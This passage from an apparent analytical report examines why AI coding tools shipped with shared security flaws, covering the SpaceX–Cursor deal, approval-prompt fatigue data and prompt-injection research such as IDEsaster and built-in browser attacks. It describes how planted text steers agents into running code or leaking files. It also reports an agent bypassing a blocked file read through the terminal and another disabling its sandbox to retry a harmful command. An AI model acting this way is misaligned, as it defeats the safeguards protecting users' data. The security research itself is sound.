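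Cursor had data and customers, but not enough computers to train the best models. On 21 April 2026 it announced a partnership with SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which by then also owned his AI business. SpaceX gained the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion or pay $10 billion to work with it, according to WTOP's *SpaceX buys AI coding startup Cursor for $60 billion* (2026). If the purchase fell through, Cursor would get $1.5 billion in cash and $8.5 billion of free computing, according to Bao.

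SpaceX announced in June that it would buy Cursor, and the acquisition took effect on 14 August 2026, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal*. The price was about 22 times Cursor's reported annual revenue of $2.7 billion. WTOP suggests that Cursor's access to expert software engineers was part of the attraction. Musk said that recent versions of Grok, his company's AI model, had improved significantly after training on a large amount of Cursor's data.

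Cursor expected its acquisition by SpaceX to make it less dependent on suppliers. It said SpaceX's chips would let it build stronger models that are "also more economical to run" (Sunil, 2026, *SpaceX completes $60 billion acquisition of Cursor AI*). By then it was already offering Grok 4.5, which it had built with SpaceX's AI division in July (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*).

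But Cursor also lost a supplier because of the sale. Two weeks after it closed, OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* announced that OpenAI would stop providing models to Cursor and proposed 12 November as the last day. OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service, because Musk's companies had broken contracts before. OpenAI also sells a competing agent, so it had a commercial reason to stop supplying Cursor. It gave 76 days' notice, the most its contract provided for.

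A forced change of model can affect security even when nothing else in the product changes. Liu and colleagues found that how often planted instructions worked varied widely across the combinations of editors, models and projects they tested. A vendor that has tested its agent with one model would need to repeat at least some of those tests with another, and a supplier's deadline might leave little time to do so.

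### Microsoft turns back to its own agent

Microsoft responded to its new rivals by putting pressure on GitHub, which it had mostly left alone since buying it in 2018. Citing one person briefed on the situation, Dotan reported in July 2025 that Nadella had made beating Cursor a top priority over the previous month and put "enormous pressure" on the GitHub team. Jay Parikh, who led Microsoft's group for AI platforms and developer tools, was among the executives taking closer control of GitHub.

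That October, reporters described an internal meeting at which Parikh spoke about shipping several times a day. When releases are frequent, each one contains fewer changes, so reviewers have less to check and engineers can undo mistakes more easily. But nobody can properly examine a new kind of tool access in a few hours, so a team that releases this often has to review such features separately before adding them to a daily release, or ship them unreviewed.

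In December 2025, Microsoft gave thousands of employees access to Claude Code, a competing coding agent, and encouraged designers and project managers as well as developers to try it. It became so popular that it was undermining Copilot CLI, GitHub's command-line agent, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft pulls Claude Code licenses*. Microsoft then decided to cancel most of the licenses. It expected to end Claude Code use by late June 2026 in the division that makes Windows, Microsoft 365 and Surface.

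Rajesh Jha, who ran that division, told employees that Claude Code had been an important part of what Microsoft learned. He wrote that Microsoft could work directly with GitHub to adapt Copilot CLI to its own code and security requirements. Sources also told reporters that Microsoft wanted to cut costs before its financial year ended on 30 June, and both reasons may be true. Microsoft kept offering Anthropic's models through Copilot CLI, so the change made it less dependent on Anthropic's agent but not on Anthropic's models. The Decoder also reports that Microsoft had recently considered buying Cursor, then looked at other companies instead.

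Jha's memo is some evidence that Microsoft considered security when choosing an agent for itself. Using Copilot CLI internally also gives Microsoft a stronger reason to make it safe, since a flaw could expose the code of Windows or Microsoft 365. This raises λ, the vendor's share of the harm, in the rule for skipping a review. But the decision also pressured GitHub to match Claude Code's features quickly, while thousands of colleagues waited for them.

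### Does rivalry shorten security review?

Three of these accounts show executives demanding speed because of competitors: Dotan's report about Nadella, the description of Parikh's meeting, and Bao's account of Truell's. Dotan's has the weakest sourcing, with a single source, while two employees described what Truell said. None of the three mentions anyone shortening or dropping a security check, or reviewers wanting to delay a launch. They support the claim that competition raises d, but they don't show whether a higher d led anyone to do less security work. Direct evidence of that would be a memo, a reviewer's account or a record of an overruled objection.

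Anthropic's prospectus comes closer to describing a choice between caution and competition, though it concerns the development of new AI models. Mowshowitz reads it as saying that Anthropic won't slow the most advanced development alone, because slowing down would be useless unless the whole industry did it. The company also tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't use AI to speed up its own research. This matches the prediction that competitive pressure makes vendors slow down only when their rivals do. But a security review for a coding tool is a much smaller step than a pause in AI development, and a company might refuse the pause but still do the review.

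The timing of releases is only indirect evidence that vendors added agents to keep up with competitors. The three main command-line agents came out within a few months of each other, and GitHub took only eight weeks to move Copilot's agent mode from a preview to the stable edition of VS Code. Competition probably explains some of this timing, but the companies may also have moved together because models had become good enough to finish programming tasks, or because developers wanted agents. Menlo Ventures reports that agent traffic on OpenRouter tripled in the week after Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025. A jump like that gives every vendor a reason to act at once, even if it isn't worried about competitors.

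Release dates are also weak evidence of how long a review took, because the review could have started months before the first preview. Despite competition, Microsoft started with a fairly strict design in which the agent had to ask before running terminal commands, although it has since loosened that design.

Cloud consoles might be a better comparison because rivalry there is weaker. A developer can replace VS Code with Cursor in an afternoon, but moving a company's servers from Azure to AWS can take months, and few customers would do it for a better agent. If rivalry makes vendors careless, Microsoft should be more careful in Azure than in VS Code. It roughly is, since users must confirm every change Azure's agents make but can turn approvals off in VS Code. But a bad change to a live service can hurt more people than a bad edit to a file, so Microsoft would have reason to be more careful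 in Azure even without rivals in either market.

### What an established vendor has to lose

Established vendors also have a reputation to protect. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, 65% of companies preferred established vendors' products when they were available, citing trust, easier purchasing and a better fit with their existing systems. Microsoft sells many of its customers Windows, Office and Azure as well as Copilot, and a serious failure in Copilot could make them reconsider all four products.

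In the earlier example, the vendor skipped a review worth $100,000 to it because the delay would have cost $300,000. Suppose an incident would also cost the vendor $15 million in profit from its other products. The review makes an incident two percentage points less likely, so it would be worth another $300,000. Its total value of $400,000 would then exceed the cost of the delay, and the vendor would do the review. A startup with only one product would not face this additional loss.

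The survey can't show that established vendors behave this way. It wasn't a random sample, and "trust" could mean either confidence that Microsoft will still exist in ten years or confidence in its security. Trust may also weaken the incentive if customers examine a familiar company's agent less closely than a startup's. Cursor, meanwhile, has kept growing since researchers disclosed flaws in its product.

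Customers' trust also seems to give established vendors less of an advantage in coding than elsewhere. Menlo Ventures found that these vendors took 91% of the money companies spent on AI for IT, 88% for data science and 68% for human resources, but only 4% for coding. In an earlier survey cited by Wang and colleagues, developers' ratings of Microsoft Copilot fell by 48 points on a common measure of customer satisfaction after they tried Cursor. A manager deciding whether to delay a coding agent therefore faces an immediate risk of losing customers to a better product, while a security failure may never do any damage.

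## Do developers want agents with broad access?

Microsoft lost developers to Claude Code and Cursor because many of them preferred those agents, but that isn't evidence that they wanted an agent with access to more of their files and accounts. When a developer asks an agent to fix the failing tests in auth.ts, the agent needs the project folder and a way to run the tests. It can often also read the key to the company's cloud account, stored elsewhere on the same laptop, but it doesn't need that key to fix the tests.

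Developers may also want to leave an agent working without having to answer approval prompts. Reducing interruptions doesn't have to mean giving the agent broader access, since an agent in a sandbox can work for an hour without requesting approval. Nor does requiring approval for every command necessarily narrow an agent's access, which may still extend to everything the developer can reach.

### What developers tell surveys

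Developers want agents. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that 90% of professional developers used them at work at least weekly between May and July, and 68% used them daily. JetBrains surveyed more than 15,000 developers in eight languages, set quotas for each region, and weighted the answers, partly to correct for how well respondents knew its products. JetBrains sells coding agents, so it benefits from high reported use, but it also reported that only about 9% of developers used its own AI at work, compared with 39% for Claude Code.

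Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) drew 30,903 responses, mostly through the company's question-and-answer site for programmers. Of the 14,428 people who rated their attitude to using AI at work, 62% were favorable and 22% unfavorable. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) cautions that respondents chose to take part, so they aren't a random sample. People who still visit the site when they could ask a chatbot may be less keen on AI than other developers.

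That could partly explain why Stack Overflow finds fewer people using agents. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) surveyed 1,100 developers and other professionals in late April and found that 59% used agents at work, up from 31% a year earlier. Even among full-stack developers, only 40% used them daily, far below JetBrains' 68%. JetBrains ran its survey slightly later and counted both local and remote agents, which may account for some of the gap. Both companies found rapid growth. In 2025, 38% of Stack Overflow's respondents had no plans to use agents, according to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping*.

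Many people who use AI trust it only under supervision. When Stack Overflow's main survey asked how much respondents trusted "the output from AI tools or AI agents" in their work, the largest group, 48%, said they trusted it when they could easily verify it. Only 6.6% trusted it for many tasks, including important decisions. Stack Overflow reports that the total share expressing some trust rose from 31% in 2025 to 87%, but these figures may not be comparable, because the 2025 survey asked people to rate their trust on a scale, and someone who trusts only what they can check might have chosen "distrust".

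The question is also about output, which a developer can inspect before using it. Nobody can check a deleted database in that way.

The April survey's questions were closer to the issue of access. 60% said they block agents from making unapproved changes to systems, and 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that in the main survey, 67% used AI to write code in familiar areas, but only 20% used it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot production systems, which are the live systems customers depend on. The main survey shows which tasks people give to AI, but not what the AI could access while doing them. For example, an agent that only fixes tests may run on a laptop that holds a production password.

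### What they do with approval prompts

Developers appear less cautious in Anthropic's data on Claude Code than they do in surveys. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%.

Many users also choose to see fewer permission prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets the agent run some terminal commands without asking. Anthropic says 5% allow any command, and another 43% allow interpreters such as Python. An interpreter runs whatever code it receives, so allowing Python is close to allowing any command. These are probably shares of all active users, in which case almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched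 off.

These figures may be consistent with Stack Overflow's. The two companies studied different people, and a developer who approves every prompt can truthfully say that the agent makes no unapproved changes.

Developers also give agents more freedom as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the agent and step in when needed.

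But the experienced users in this study were unusual. It covered people who had signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it in February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have wanted automatic approval from the beginning.

The interruptions are also weak evidence that people were guarding against harm. People most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or corrections, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. Another 17% came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Stopping a dangerous action isn't among the common reasons Anthropic lists. Someone watching the agent may notice that it has misunderstood a test, but a command that sends a key to a stranger can finish before anyone reacts.

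### Trust, fatigue or absence

A 97% approval rate could mean that users trust the agent or that they have stopped reading the prompts. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous. A careful reader who objects only to danger would approve 99.9% of prompts, and someone who never reads them would approve 100%, so it is hard to tell the two apart from the overall rate. Some of the 3% that users refuse are presumably harmless but unhelpful commands.

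Anthropic suspects fatigue, noting that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes before starting a task, so they evidently can say no. But developers may reject a plan because they prefer another way of writing the code, rather than because of safety concerns. They may read plans closely because they trust the agent to choose sensible commands once the plan is right.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding experiment, without telling them which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

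The decline looks like fatigue, but someone who has seen 50 harmless commands also has some reason to expect the next one to be harmless. And unless the dangerous prompt appeared at random points, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

The 17% matters more than the decline because it means that about five testers in six approved the dangerous command even early in the session, before they had seen many prompts. They may have been used to approving prompts in their normal work, or they may not have recognized the danger. They were also working in a test environment where they had nothing to lose, so developers might be more careful with their own code. Approval rates are poor evidence of demand for broad access, because a person can approve a clearly dangerous command without necessarily deciding that an agent should be able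 to run it.

Vendors could learn more by measuring how long people look at each approval prompt. A user who trusts the agent but still pays attention would probably slow down when an unusual command appears. A tired user would probably approve everything equally fast and become more careful after a break. Knowing where people switch prompts off would also help. People who do so mainly on spare machines with no valuable passwords are managing the risk, while those who do so just as often on the laptop they use to run the company's servers probably aren't thinking about it.

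Some people switch permission prompts off because they won't be there to answer them. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that under the old default, a developer couldn't start a large task and walk away. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, describes review becoming a bottleneck when sessions last for hours or several run at once. The robotics company Nuro runs research agents overnight.

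### Fewer prompts without wider access

An agent can interrupt users less often even with less access, as Anthropic's sandbox for Claude Code shows. The sandbox lets Claude Code write only inside the project's workspace and blocks network access unless the user allows it. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that this reduced permission prompts by 84%.

Anthropic describes the sandbox as high-maintenance, because users have to configure each new capability, and tasks that need the network or the rest of the machine don't work inside it. A developer whose tests download a package or query a shared database will quickly run into these limits, but needs wider access only to that package registry or database. Many people will switch off every check if doing so takes a second and opening the connection they need takes half an hour.

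Auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026 and which relies on a classifier, also reduces interruptions. The agent runs under the same account as before, so developers who choose it aren't asking for more access. Auto mode even suspends the broadest permission rules that users have written, including blanket permission to run Python.

In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic also examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found at least one seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own modes, so the two groups may have been doing different work. When Anthropic first described auto mode, the system had missed 17% of a small set of real cases in which Claude went beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic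 said then that auto mode was arguably a step backward for anyone who carefully reviewed every action.

People who know the dangers well also dislike approval prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) reports that Cat Wu, who works on Claude Code, said almost everyone at Anthropic uses auto mode. Willison, an independent programmer who has long warned about prompt injection, agrees that auto mode is better than constant approval prompts, but he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims. He would rather give agents narrow access, and is looking for a productive way to run them without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

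### Users who asked for less

Some developers don't want the agent at all, or at least want to decide where it appears. In May 2025, a GitHub user asked for a way to block issues and pull requests written by Copilot from their own repositories. By September, the request was the most popular discussion on GitHub's community forum in the previous 12 months, The Register reported. The second most popular was a complaint that users couldn't turn off Copilot's code reviews. In February 2026, GitHub let project owners disable pull requests or accept them only from collaborators, which blocks unwanted AI contributions but also blocks people new to the project.

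Two code editors responded to people who object to AI by letting them turn it off. In July 2025, Zed, which had promoted its AI features heavily, added a single setting that disables all of them. VS Code added a similar setting that year. In both editors, AI features stay available unless the user disables them.

The dispute over Windows was more about access. In November 2025, Pavan Davuluri, who runs Windows at Microsoft, wrote on X that Windows was evolving into an "agentic OS". The replies were overwhelmingly hostile, and many people said Microsoft should fix Windows first. Microsoft was then testing a feature that gave agents their own workspace on the PC and access to common folders such as Documents and Desktop. The feature was off by default, and Microsoft warned about prompt injection on its support page. In December, Microsoft revised that page to say agents would need the user's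 consent before opening those folders. In March 2026, Davuluri promised to remove unnecessary Copilot buttons from Windows apps, starting with Notepad, Photos, Widgets and Snipping Tool.

Windows has far more users than any code editor, and most of them aren't developers, so their anger is weak evidence of what programmers want from Claude Code. Popular forum posts also come from the people who care most. Still, Microsoft kept its agents but narrowed what they could do without asking, which suggests it thought it could give up some access without losing the product. Removing the Copilot buttons reduces how often people encounter AI but doesn't change what an agent can access.

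### Who decides

A developer who installs Claude Code at home chooses the agent and its settings, but at work the employer may choose both. Business Insider reported in June 2025 that Julia Liuson, then head of Microsoft's developer division, had told managers that using AI was "no longer optional" and that they should consider it when judging performance. That August, Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said he had given engineers a week to start using Copilot or Cursor and had fired some who missed the deadline without a good reason.

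Mandates like these make surveys of AI use at work weaker evidence of demand. The 90% that JetBrains reported must include some people who would rather not use an agent. Neither mandate required employees to give an agent broad access, but an engineer whose manager counts AI use and expects more output has less reason to spend time reading prompts or configuring a sandbox.

Employers can also push toward caution. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode, which keeps some checks, because engineers tired of prompts were starting to bypass permission checks entirely. Garner Health used central settings to make auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees. An employer has more reason than an individual developer to restrict an agent because the employer owns the data at risk. But the managers who make these decisions may worry less than some of their colleagues. In Stack Overflow's April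 survey, engineering managers were less concerned about security than software architects were.

For everyone else, the vendor chooses the default setting. Until August 2026, Claude Code asked for approval by default, and new users kept at least some manual approval in about 80% of their sessions. From 14 August, Anthropic started new sessions in auto mode on its Pro, Max and Team plans, unless the user or an administrator had set another default. It initially left auto mode optional for its largest business customers to give administrators time to review the change.

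Most new users stayed with manual approval when it was the default, so if most now stay in auto mode, that won't prove they prefer it. Users who switch away from a default give better evidence of what they want. Users had deliberately started a quarter of sessions without any permission checks, even though Anthropic warned them against it, so by that measure there was real demand for fewer prompts.

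Revenue doesn't obviously explain the new default. Anthropic changed the default first on subscription plans, where a busier agent can cost the company money, and it stopped charging those users for the classifier's computing. It could still gain if users who get more done renew or upgrade. Anthropic reports that Team and Enterprise customers who use auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests, but the most productive developers may have been the first to adopt it.

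### How much of the access does demand explain?

Demand from developers explains why vendors built agents, why they keep removing permission prompts, and part of why agents have the access they do. An agent that can't run terminal commands can't test its own work, so anyone who wants an agent to fix their tests must want it to have some kind of terminal. Anthropic reports that people who use Claude Code spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, and they would presumably object if it could no longer run their code.

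There is much less evidence that developers want an agent to reach every file, password and account that they can reach themselves. Most people never choose this access separately, because it comes with running the agent under their own account. The best evidence that some do want it is that a quarter of sessions started without permission checks even though Claude Code already offered a sandbox. But the sandbox was harder to use, and Anthropic doesn't say how many of the people who skipped the checks understood the risk or worked on isolated machines. They may only have wanted to avoid interruptions.

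This affects d, the vendor's cost of delay. Holding back an agent for three months could be very expensive when 68% of developers use one every day. Releasing it on time with access only to the project folder and an approved list of websites could cost far less, if adding a website takes one click. Demand would explain broad access well if users who understood the risk then gave the agent full access anyway. If most of them left the limits alone, vendors could have restricted access from the start without losing many customers.

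## Why did so many coding tools share the same flaws?

In 2025, security researchers found nearly identical flaws in coding tools from companies with very different businesses. Inexperience with agents would likely lead all these vendors to make similar mistakes, however they earned their money, but if competition for sales had made them careless, products under less commercial pressure should have had fewer of these flaws.

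Security researcher Ari Marzouk spent six months testing more than ten AI coding tools and found that all of them were vulnerable. In December 2025 he reported over 30 flaws, 24 of them with CVEs, under the name IDEsaster, according to The Hacker News. Tom's Hardware's *Critical flaws found in AI development tools are dubbed an 'IDEsaster'* lists GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Windsurf, Kiro, Zed, Roo Code, Junie, Cline, Gemini CLI and Claude Code among the vulnerable tools. Their makers include Microsoft, Google, AWS, JetBrains, Anthropic, and several startups and open-source projects.

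Marzouk chose the products himself and was looking for one kind of flaw, so his results don't show how secure these tools were overall. The total of 30 flaws also includes the same mistake once for each product that had it, so there may be only a handful of different mistakes.

### Safe for a person, unsafe for an agent

In each attack, planted text took control of the agent, which then used an action that didn't need the user's approval. That action triggered an ordinary feature of the editor, which leaked data or ran the attacker's code. Earlier attacks had mostly misused the agent's own tools or changed its configuration, but IDEsaster used features that had been in the editors long before the agents.

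Editors keep many settings in ordinary files, often inside the project folder, and some of these settings specify which program the editor runs for a particular job. This was fairly safe while only the developer changed them, because a developer can already run any program on the machine. But an agent that is allowed to edit any file in the project can also change those settings, and so choose which programs the editor runs. The Hacker News reports that, by default, the affected tools automatically approved edits inside the project, so an attack could succeed without the user doing anything.

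Other flaws leaked data. Some editors automatically fetch a description of a file's format from the web to check the file for errors. An attacker who controlled the agent could use that request to send out private data without the agent opening a terminal. Resilient Cyber, a podcast that interviewed Marzouk, reports that such leaks still happened in his tests with approval controls and previews of each change turned on.

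Marzouk says the tools shared flaws because vendors left the base software out of their threat models. "They treat their features as inherently safe because they've been there for years," he told The Hacker News. He proposed a principle called "Secure for AI", which says that vendors adding an agent to a product should also check how the agent could misuse the product's existing features.

Copilot's design supports this explanation. From the first preview of agent mode, Copilot had to ask before running a terminal command, but it could edit project files without asking. If Microsoft had knowingly accepted that an attacker might run code through the agent, it would have had little reason to require approval for terminal commands. Copilot's designers more likely assumed that developers could inspect and undo file edits, and overlooked the files that control the editor.

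User demand is a weak explanation for why vendors left the files that control what the editor runs unprotected. Few people would want to approve every edit, but there are only a few of these files, so asking for approval before changing them would have interrupted users much less often.

VS Code's restricted mode for untrusted folders shows that Microsoft knew a project's settings could run code. The mode protects people from a project that is already malicious when they open it. It doesn't help much if the project is harmless at first and an agent changes its settings an hour later, because Microsoft designed it on the assumption that only people would change a trusted project.

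### How much of this came from shared code?

Several of the products Marzouk tested depend on VS Code. Cursor, Kiro and Windsurf are based on its open-source code, while Copilot, Cline and Roo Code can run inside it as extensions. A feature that is unsafe for an agent in VS Code is likely to be unsafe in all six, so a flaw they share this way is not six independent mistakes.

Shared code can't explain all of these flaws, because JetBrains and Zed wrote their own editors. JetBrains' agent, Junie, could still leak data through an automatic web request, and Zed could run code through its settings. Their developers seem to have made the same assumption as Microsoft's.

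Companies that copy an editor also have to keep it up to date. BeyondMachines reports that the security company Ox Security found Cursor and Windsurf using outdated versions of VS Code. Their browser engine had at least 94 known flaws, all with patches already available. Haste or a shortage of staff explains this neglect better than inexperience with agents does, since developers don't need that experience to know that old browser engines are dangerous. A company that has changed VS Code heavily may also find each update slow to install.

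### Open-source tools had the same flaws

Cline and Roo Code are open-source agents, and Zed is an open-source editor. The Hacker News gives three examples of flaws that Marzouk found in several products, and open-source tools appear in all three.

| Product | Maker | Leaking data through an automatic web request | Running code through editor settings | Running code through settings for multi-folder projects |
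|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | Microsoft | Affected, no CVE | CVE | CVE |
| Cursor | Anysphere | CVE | CVE | CVE |
| Junie | JetBrains | CVE | Not listed | Not listed |
| Kiro | AWS | Affected, no CVE | Not listed | Not listed |
| Claude Code | Anthropic | Security warning | Security warning | Not listed |
| Roo Code | Open-source project | CVE | CVE | CVE |
| Zed | Open-source project | Not listed | CVE | Not listed |

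A product marked "not listed" may have been vulnerable, since the products named are only examples. Cline was vulnerable but doesn't appear in any of the three. Still, Roo Code has the same entries as Cursor, although Cursor was earning hundreds of millions of dollars a year and Roo Code was free for companies to use.

All three open-source tools had flaws of this kind, which is some evidence against the idea that the race for sales caused them, but it doesn't rule out a large effect of competition. Suppose, for illustration, that every commercial tool had such flaws and each open-source tool had a 50% chance of having them. All three open-source tools would still have them one time in eight. Roo Code also began as a copy of Cline, so there are really only two independent cases, and both would have flaws one time in four.

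Open-source projects also compete for users and contributors. Venture-funded startups develop both Cline and Zed, and their investors expect growth even if the program is free. Google's Gemini CLI is open source too, and Google has commercial reasons to want developers to use it. A small project may also have nobody whose job is security review, so its tool could have as many flaws as one from a large company under more pressure.

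A better comparison would include agents whose makers don't compete for users, such as one a bank builds only for its own programmers. If those agents had the same flaws, competition would be a much weaker explanation.

*Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) compared seven tools that use MCP. It focused on tool poisoning, in which an attacker hides instructions in a tool description that an MCP server gives the agent. It rated Anthropic's Claude Desktop and Claude Code low to medium risk and Cursor medium to high. Among the open-source tools, Gemini CLI was medium, Continue was medium to high, and Cline was high. Langflow, which people use to build their own AI applications, ranged from low to high.

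The open-source tools did no better than the commercial ones, and perhaps slightly worse. Anthropic and Cursor also received quite different ratings, which competition can't easily explain because both sought the same customers.

The ratings are rough, though. Huang and colleagues based them on each tool's design and on existing reports, and a history of severe flaws raised a tool's rating. A popular tool that attracts many researchers could therefore look riskier than an obscure one with the same problems.

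### Did the vendors know?

Prompt injection in coding agents was already publicly known by the time Marzouk published his findings. In August 2025, Johann Rehberger, an independent researcher, published a report a day on flaws in AI tools. By the middle of the month he had covered Codex, Cursor, Claude Code, Copilot, Google's Jules and the open-source agent OpenHands, among others. Willison (2025) noted in *The Summer of Johann* that people had been discussing the problem for almost three years.

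But a vendor might know that planted text can mislead an agent without realizing that its editor's settings give the agent another way to run code. General warnings are evidence that a vendor knew about prompt injection, but only weak evidence that it had noticed a particular flaw. There is evidence that somebody already knew about the particular flaws in Google's Antigravity.

Google released Antigravity, a code editor built around agents, on 18 November 2025. It ran on Google's new model, Gemini 3 Pro, according to the security company Mindgard. Antigravity was based on Windsurf's code, which Google had licensed non-exclusively for about $2.4 billion. Rehberger had reported several flaws to Windsurf in May, so he checked whether Google had fixed them. A week after the launch, he reported that it hadn't in *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*, on his blog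 Embrace The Red.

Two of the flaws he described could leak private files, and he traced both to Windsurf. Antigravity also had no way to ask for approval before an agent used a tool from an MCP server, and by default it let the model decide which terminal commands were safe.

*Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data*, by the security company PromptArmor, shows that Antigravity warned users about data leaks when they first opened the program. But the same setup process recommended letting the agent decide when to ask for human review, and a separate screen for managing several agents encouraged people to leave them working in the background. PromptArmor thought it "extremely implausible" that users would check every action under those conditions.

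Google also published a page of known issues. Willison (2025) reports in *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* that the page listed data leaks and unwanted code execution among problems Google was working to fix, and that researchers couldn't claim rewards for reporting them. On the discussion site Hacker News (unrelated to The Hacker News), Willison quoted the page on how the agent handles private files: "While it is cautious in accessing sensitive files, there's no enforcement."

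According to Embrace The Red, Google started the page containing that sentence only after researchers had begun reporting flaws, so the sentence shows what Google knew within a week of the launch, not what it knew beforehand. The message in the setup process is better evidence of what Google knew before the launch, because writing it and building it into the program takes time. PromptArmor saw the message within a week of release, so it probably dates from the launch, although Google could have added it during that week.

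Google could have known about the risk in general and still underestimated it. The page called the agent "cautious", so Google may have expected Gemini to refuse most harmful instructions. PromptArmor's test suggests that expectation was wrong. Antigravity blocked the agent's file reader from opening a file of passwords, but the agent got around this by using the terminal. Antigravity's default list of approved websites also included one where anyone can collect data sent to them.

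Rehberger guessed that Antigravity's release had caught Google's security team "a bit off guard", though he said he was an outsider. Teams within a large company can differ in experience, and he considered Google's own Gemini CLI more mature than Antigravity. He had sent his reports to Windsurf, so the people building Antigravity may not have seen them. But he had written publicly about Windsurf's flaws in August, and Google, which was spending $2.4 billion on a license, could have read what he wrote.

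The launch date may also have mattered. Rehberger thought most of the flaws would be relatively simple to fix, so a review might have delayed Antigravity by only a few weeks. But Google released it with Gemini 3 Pro, and a later release would have missed the publicity around the new model. In the rule for skipping a review, a fixed launch date makes d large even when the delay is short. No memo or staff account shows that Google reasoned this way.

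In February 2026, Magid and Kupchik reported in *The Space Race* that Google had since fixed three flaws they found in Antigravity but left two others because it didn't think they crossed a security boundary.

Anthropic's warnings are harder to interpret. The Hacker News reports that Anthropic addressed two of Marzouk's findings in Claude Code with a security warning, but this doesn't show what Anthropic knew when it released the first preview in February 2025. Its documentation has changed a great deal since then.

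Claude Code's original default is better evidence. It required manual approval for file edits and most commands, so Anthropic evidently recognized that both could be dangerous. This protected users, at least those who read the prompts, better than Antigravity's defaults did. It also suggests that a new vendor could foresee some of the danger of file edits at a time when Microsoft, with decades of experience making editors, let its agent edit files freely.

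Warning users costs a vendor much less than redesigning the product. But a vendor that warns users about a danger and then recommends settings that expose them to it can't claim it didn't know about the danger. It might have misjudged how likely the harm was, expected others to bear the harm, or decided that users would accept the risk in return for a useful product.

### The same mistake in built-in browsers

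Many coding tools now include a browser so the agent can look at the web page it is building or read documentation. Engineers have spent decades keeping websites in ordinary browsers away from the rest of the computer. Coding tools put the browser next to an agent, a terminal and the developer's files.

Researchers warned about this early. Constantin (2025), in *Rogue MCP servers can take over Cursor's built-in browser*, described a demonstration by the security company Knostic in which a malicious MCP server could replace the pages shown in Cursor's browser. In January 2026, *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, by the security company Trail of Bits, reported a related problem in web browsers with built-in agents, where poor isolation had brought back kinds of attack that browser makers had spent years learning to prevent.

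On 29 October 2026, Gal Weizman of Forever Security published flaws in the built-in browsers of five tools: Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop. Zorz (2026) explains in *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* that ordinary browsers follow three rules. A web page can't run commands on the computer, a local file can't read the user's other files, and only the browser controls the address bar. The vendors had loosened these protections so that their AI agents could preview a project or see what was in a tab. Each tool broke at least one of the rules.

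In Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop, opening a malicious file from a project could expose files anywhere on the disk, including keys to cloud accounts. In Cursor, a web page could get the agent to run a harmful command if the user pressed Enter once. Cursor's sandbox blocked the command at first, but the agent turned the sandbox off and tried again. The result depended on the agent's model. In Copilot, a fake login page could display GitHub's real address.

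KIberblick's *Eingebaute Browser in KI-Tools angreifbar* (2026) points out that Forever Security sells software for monitoring AI agents, so the company's report is partly advertising. But KIberblick found its technical details well documented, and several vendors fixed or accepted the flaws.

KIberblick concludes that the makers of four of the five tools apparently underestimated what a web page could do with its new powers. This is the inexperience explanation again, almost a year after IDEsaster, and it may be too generous, because the three rules are old and the vendors knew them. VS Code and Claude Desktop tried to confine a local page to its project folder, but their checks missed some of the code that a page could run, which looks like an ordinary engineering mistake. Codex had no such check. *EMBRACE* (Fadda, 2026) reports that Copilot checked only whether the text a page supplied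 looked like a web address, not whether it matched the page's real address. This resembles the failures to check outside input that He and colleagues found in MCP software, and a standard review should have caught it.

Some of the vendors' responses are more encouraging. GitHub fixed the flaw in Copilot on 13 October, before Forever Security had reported it. Cursor took three weeks to fix its flaw, but published no security notice. OpenAI hadn't fixed Codex 94 days after receiving a report, but said it was working on the problem.

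Microsoft rejected the report about VS Code because users must first say that they trust the project, and Anthropic initially gave the same reason for Claude Desktop. IDEsaster had already shown that this safeguard is weak once an agent is involved. Weizman also doubts that the question protects anyone, since everyone agrees to trust the project. "Not trusting a project inside an AI harness makes it unusable," he told Zorz.

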